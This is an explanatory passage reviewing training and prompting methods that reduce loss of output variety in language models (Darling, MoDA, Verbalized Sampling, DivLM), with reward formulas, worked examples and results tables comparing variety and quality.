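Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put variety into the reward itself. They trained a classifier on human labels to decide whether two answers mean essentially the same thing. Their method, Darling, has the policy write eight answers to each prompt and gives each one the reward

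quality score × share of the other answers that differ from it.

If five of eight lighthouse stories are about the same family secret, each of them differs from three of the other seven. Multiplying by that fraction, 3/7, reduces a quality score of 1.0 to a reward of 0.43, while a ghost story unlike the others keeps its full score of 0.8. A unique but terrible story with a quality score of 0.1 gets only 0.1. The multiplication works as intended only if quality scores are positive, because a negative score becomes worse when the story is more unusual.

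This changes which mixture of stories training favours. Suppose again that family secrets have a quality score of 1.0, ghost stories and comedies have 0.8, and the classifier treats all stories of one type as the same. If a share p of the policy's stories are family secrets, their average reward is 1.0 · (1 − p), so it falls as they become more common. The three types earn equal rewards when 43% of stories are family secrets, 29% are ghost stories and 29% are comedies:

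1.0 × (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.8 × (1 − 0.29) ≈ 0.57.

Without a KL penalty, an ordinary reward would favour writing only family secrets. Darling keeps all three types, but its average quality score is 0.89 instead of 1.0. So in this example it balances variety and quality much more evenly but doesn't remove the trade-off between them.

Training for variety may also help the model find better answers. The researchers trained two sizes of Llama on 10,000 general chat prompts. They used NoveltyBench, a test with short open-ended requests, to count how many answers to the same request differed in meaning. They measured quality by Elo rating on a separate creative-writing test judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

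| Model | Different answers | Creative-writing Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 5.28 | 636 |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 659 |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 639 |
| Darling | 5.49 | 905 |
| Llama 70B, before training | 2.95 | 737 |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.31 | 1,261 |
| Darling | 4.26 | 1,531 |

Darling did better than GRPO on both measures at both sizes, and it stayed ahead on NoveltyBench's measures of variety and quality when the researchers varied the temperature. This is good evidence that it reduced the trade-off for short requests. The evidence for stories is incomplete, because the creative-writing test measured quality and NoveltyBench measured variety, on different prompts. The classifier also learned from the same human labels that NoveltyBench uses to determine whether two answers differ.

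One published example shows a drawback that these scores can miss. A user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" all four times. After training with Darling, it names three different shops in four attempts, but adds a long list of reasons every time.

### Assigning a role to each answer

The methods so far try to make a model's ordinary answers more varied, whereas MoDA, described in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), lets the user turn variety on and off. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with a system prompt that assigns it a different numbered role, such as "You are role 3". The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how to make them differ. A user who leaves out the role gets an ordinary answer.

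Each answer earns a reward for quality. It also earns one for its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five answers, so a near-copy earns almost nothing for variety even if the rest of the group is very different. But an answer gets this second reward only if its quality score reaches

lowest score + α · (highest score − average score),

where the scores belong to five answers by the starting model and α sets how strict the threshold is. If they scored 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α were 0.5, the threshold would be 3. Further penalties discourage excessive length, switching to another language and mentioning the role.

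The paper's "creative writing" results come from NoveltyBench and a set of open-ended chat prompts. For the chat prompts, the quality figure is the model's accuracy on general tests such as school maths, which doesn't measure how good the varied answers were. NoveltyBench has its own quality score, and the results differ greatly between models.

| Starting model | Distance before and after | Quality before and after |
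|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 → 0.39 | 4.80 → 6.17 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.41 → 0.52 | 4.14 → 2.70 |

MoDA increased variety in all four cases, but quality rose in two and fell sharply in the other two, including the one with the largest gain in variety. MoDA can therefore improve both, but it doesn't do so reliably.

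Its answers can also be more alike than the distances suggest. When the researchers asked for a well-received book, the original Qwen model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles gave six different titles, but four of them contained "Night" or "Midnight": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

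*Verbalized Sampling*, which attributes part of the loss of variety to typicality bias, also proposes a remedy that needs no training. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers and the probability of each, instead of a single answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee "and their corresponding probabilities". A program then picks one joke at random, weighted by the listed probabilities.

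The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, which makes it easier to avoid repeating them. But if it writes much the same list each time, a thousand people who send the same request will still get only about five different answers between them. Five complete stories would also make a very long response. A writer could instead ask for five premises and have the model expand one, much as Lanchantin and colleagues turned keywords into stories.

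Asking for the probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with asking for all the answers at once, on simple questions that have many answers. When models gave up to 100 answers, the simpler prompt covered 92% of the possible answers with Llama and 93% with GPT-4o. Adding the request for probabilities to that prompt raised Llama's coverage to 94% but lowered GPT-4o's to 87%. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 89% with Llama and 78% with GPT-4o. These questions are very different from stories, so the results show only that the simpler request is worth trying first.

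### Variety that these measures miss

Most of these methods define variety by words, probabilities or embeddings. Li and colleagues object in *Narrative Flattening* that such measures don't specify which properties of a story are worth preserving. A story about a lighthouse and one about a bank robbery can have very different embeddings even if both open with the weather and move from grief to consolation.

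*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, provides evidence for this objection. It found that stories' emotional arcs (how the mood changes from beginning to end) and types of opening became more uniform even when the models had training designed to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes this to implicit signals in the preference data, which the model exploits and amplifies.

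That explanation fits the way the rewards work. Suppose a reward model scores hopeful endings slightly higher, and a policy trained with Darling writes eight stories with different characters and settings. If the classifier labels all eight as different, each keeps its full quality score, and the hopeful ones score highest. Training then favours hopeful endings just as it would without the reward for variety.

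| Method | What counts as variety in training | How the researchers tested variety | Who judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Low probability, rare words or an LLM's verdict | Word counts and similar measures | A reward model |
| Diversified DPO | Embedding distance in meaning and style | The same distances, and people reading summaries | A reward model and five of the authors |
| Darling | A classifier's verdict on meaning | A similar classifier and word sequences | LLM judges |
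| MoDA | Embedding distance | Embeddings and a classifier | Automatic scores |
| DivLM | Genre, tone, style and names | The same properties, embeddings and human ratings | An LLM judge and three people |

The last method, DivLM, goes furthest beyond wording and embeddings in measuring variety. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos designed it for short stories. They trained base models on passages from 150 books, then restored much of their ability to follow instructions by adding 60% of the difference between the original chat and base models' parameters. Next they trained the models with GRPO, generating ten stories per prompt. An LLM judge assigned each story one of nine genres, one of three tones (humorous, sombre or neutral) and one of three styles (mostly description, action or dialogue).

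A story earns more for variety if its group is spread evenly over these categories. If eight of ten stories are sombre, each of those gets 0.33 for tone, and a single humorous one gets 0.67. For names, the reward is

(1 − average share of the other nine stories that contain each name)⁵,

with a limit that stops the policy from earning more by adding lots of names. If Elias is the only name in a story and appears in five of the other nine, the reward is about 0.02. If he appears in none of them, it is 1. A story gets these rewards only if it passes at least two of three basic checks: it follows the prompt, is complete and contains no remarks outside the story.

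The most useful result comes from comparing the rewards for genre, tone, style and names with a single reward for embedding distance. Coverage is the share of available categories that appear among ten stories.

| Measure | Original Llama | After training on books | Then rewarded for embedding distance | Then rewarded for story properties (DivLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.125 | 0.174 | 0.230 | 0.226 |
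| Genres covered | 21% | 27% | 32% | 38% |
| Tones covered | 60% | 72% | 62% | 83% |
| Styles covered | 54% | 68% | 54% | 80% |

Rewarding embedding distance increased that distance but made the stories less varied in tone and style. DivLM achieved almost the same distance without training on it, and improved all three kinds of coverage. Developers who measured only embedding distance would have thought the two rewards equally good.

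Human raters gave DivLM 3.87 out of 5 for variety, compared with 2.95 for the retrained diversified DPO and 2.82 for another method, DQO. DivLM and DQO scored almost the same for quality (4.02 and 4.01), so DivLM's extra variety came with no visible loss of quality. The raters didn't score the original Llama, so their ratings don't show whether training improved on it. In automatic checks, the share of complete stories rose from 72.6% to 98.5% after training, but this improvement doesn't show whether the stories were more moving or had better plots.

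DivLM also doesn't reward variety in emotional arcs, openings or endings. Its ten stories could cover several genres and all three tones and still all end with a reconciliation. Developers could reward variety in endings too, but the policy could still repeat itself in other ways. A safer test would look for repetition in properties the reward doesn't cover, using a different judge from the one that supplied the training scores.
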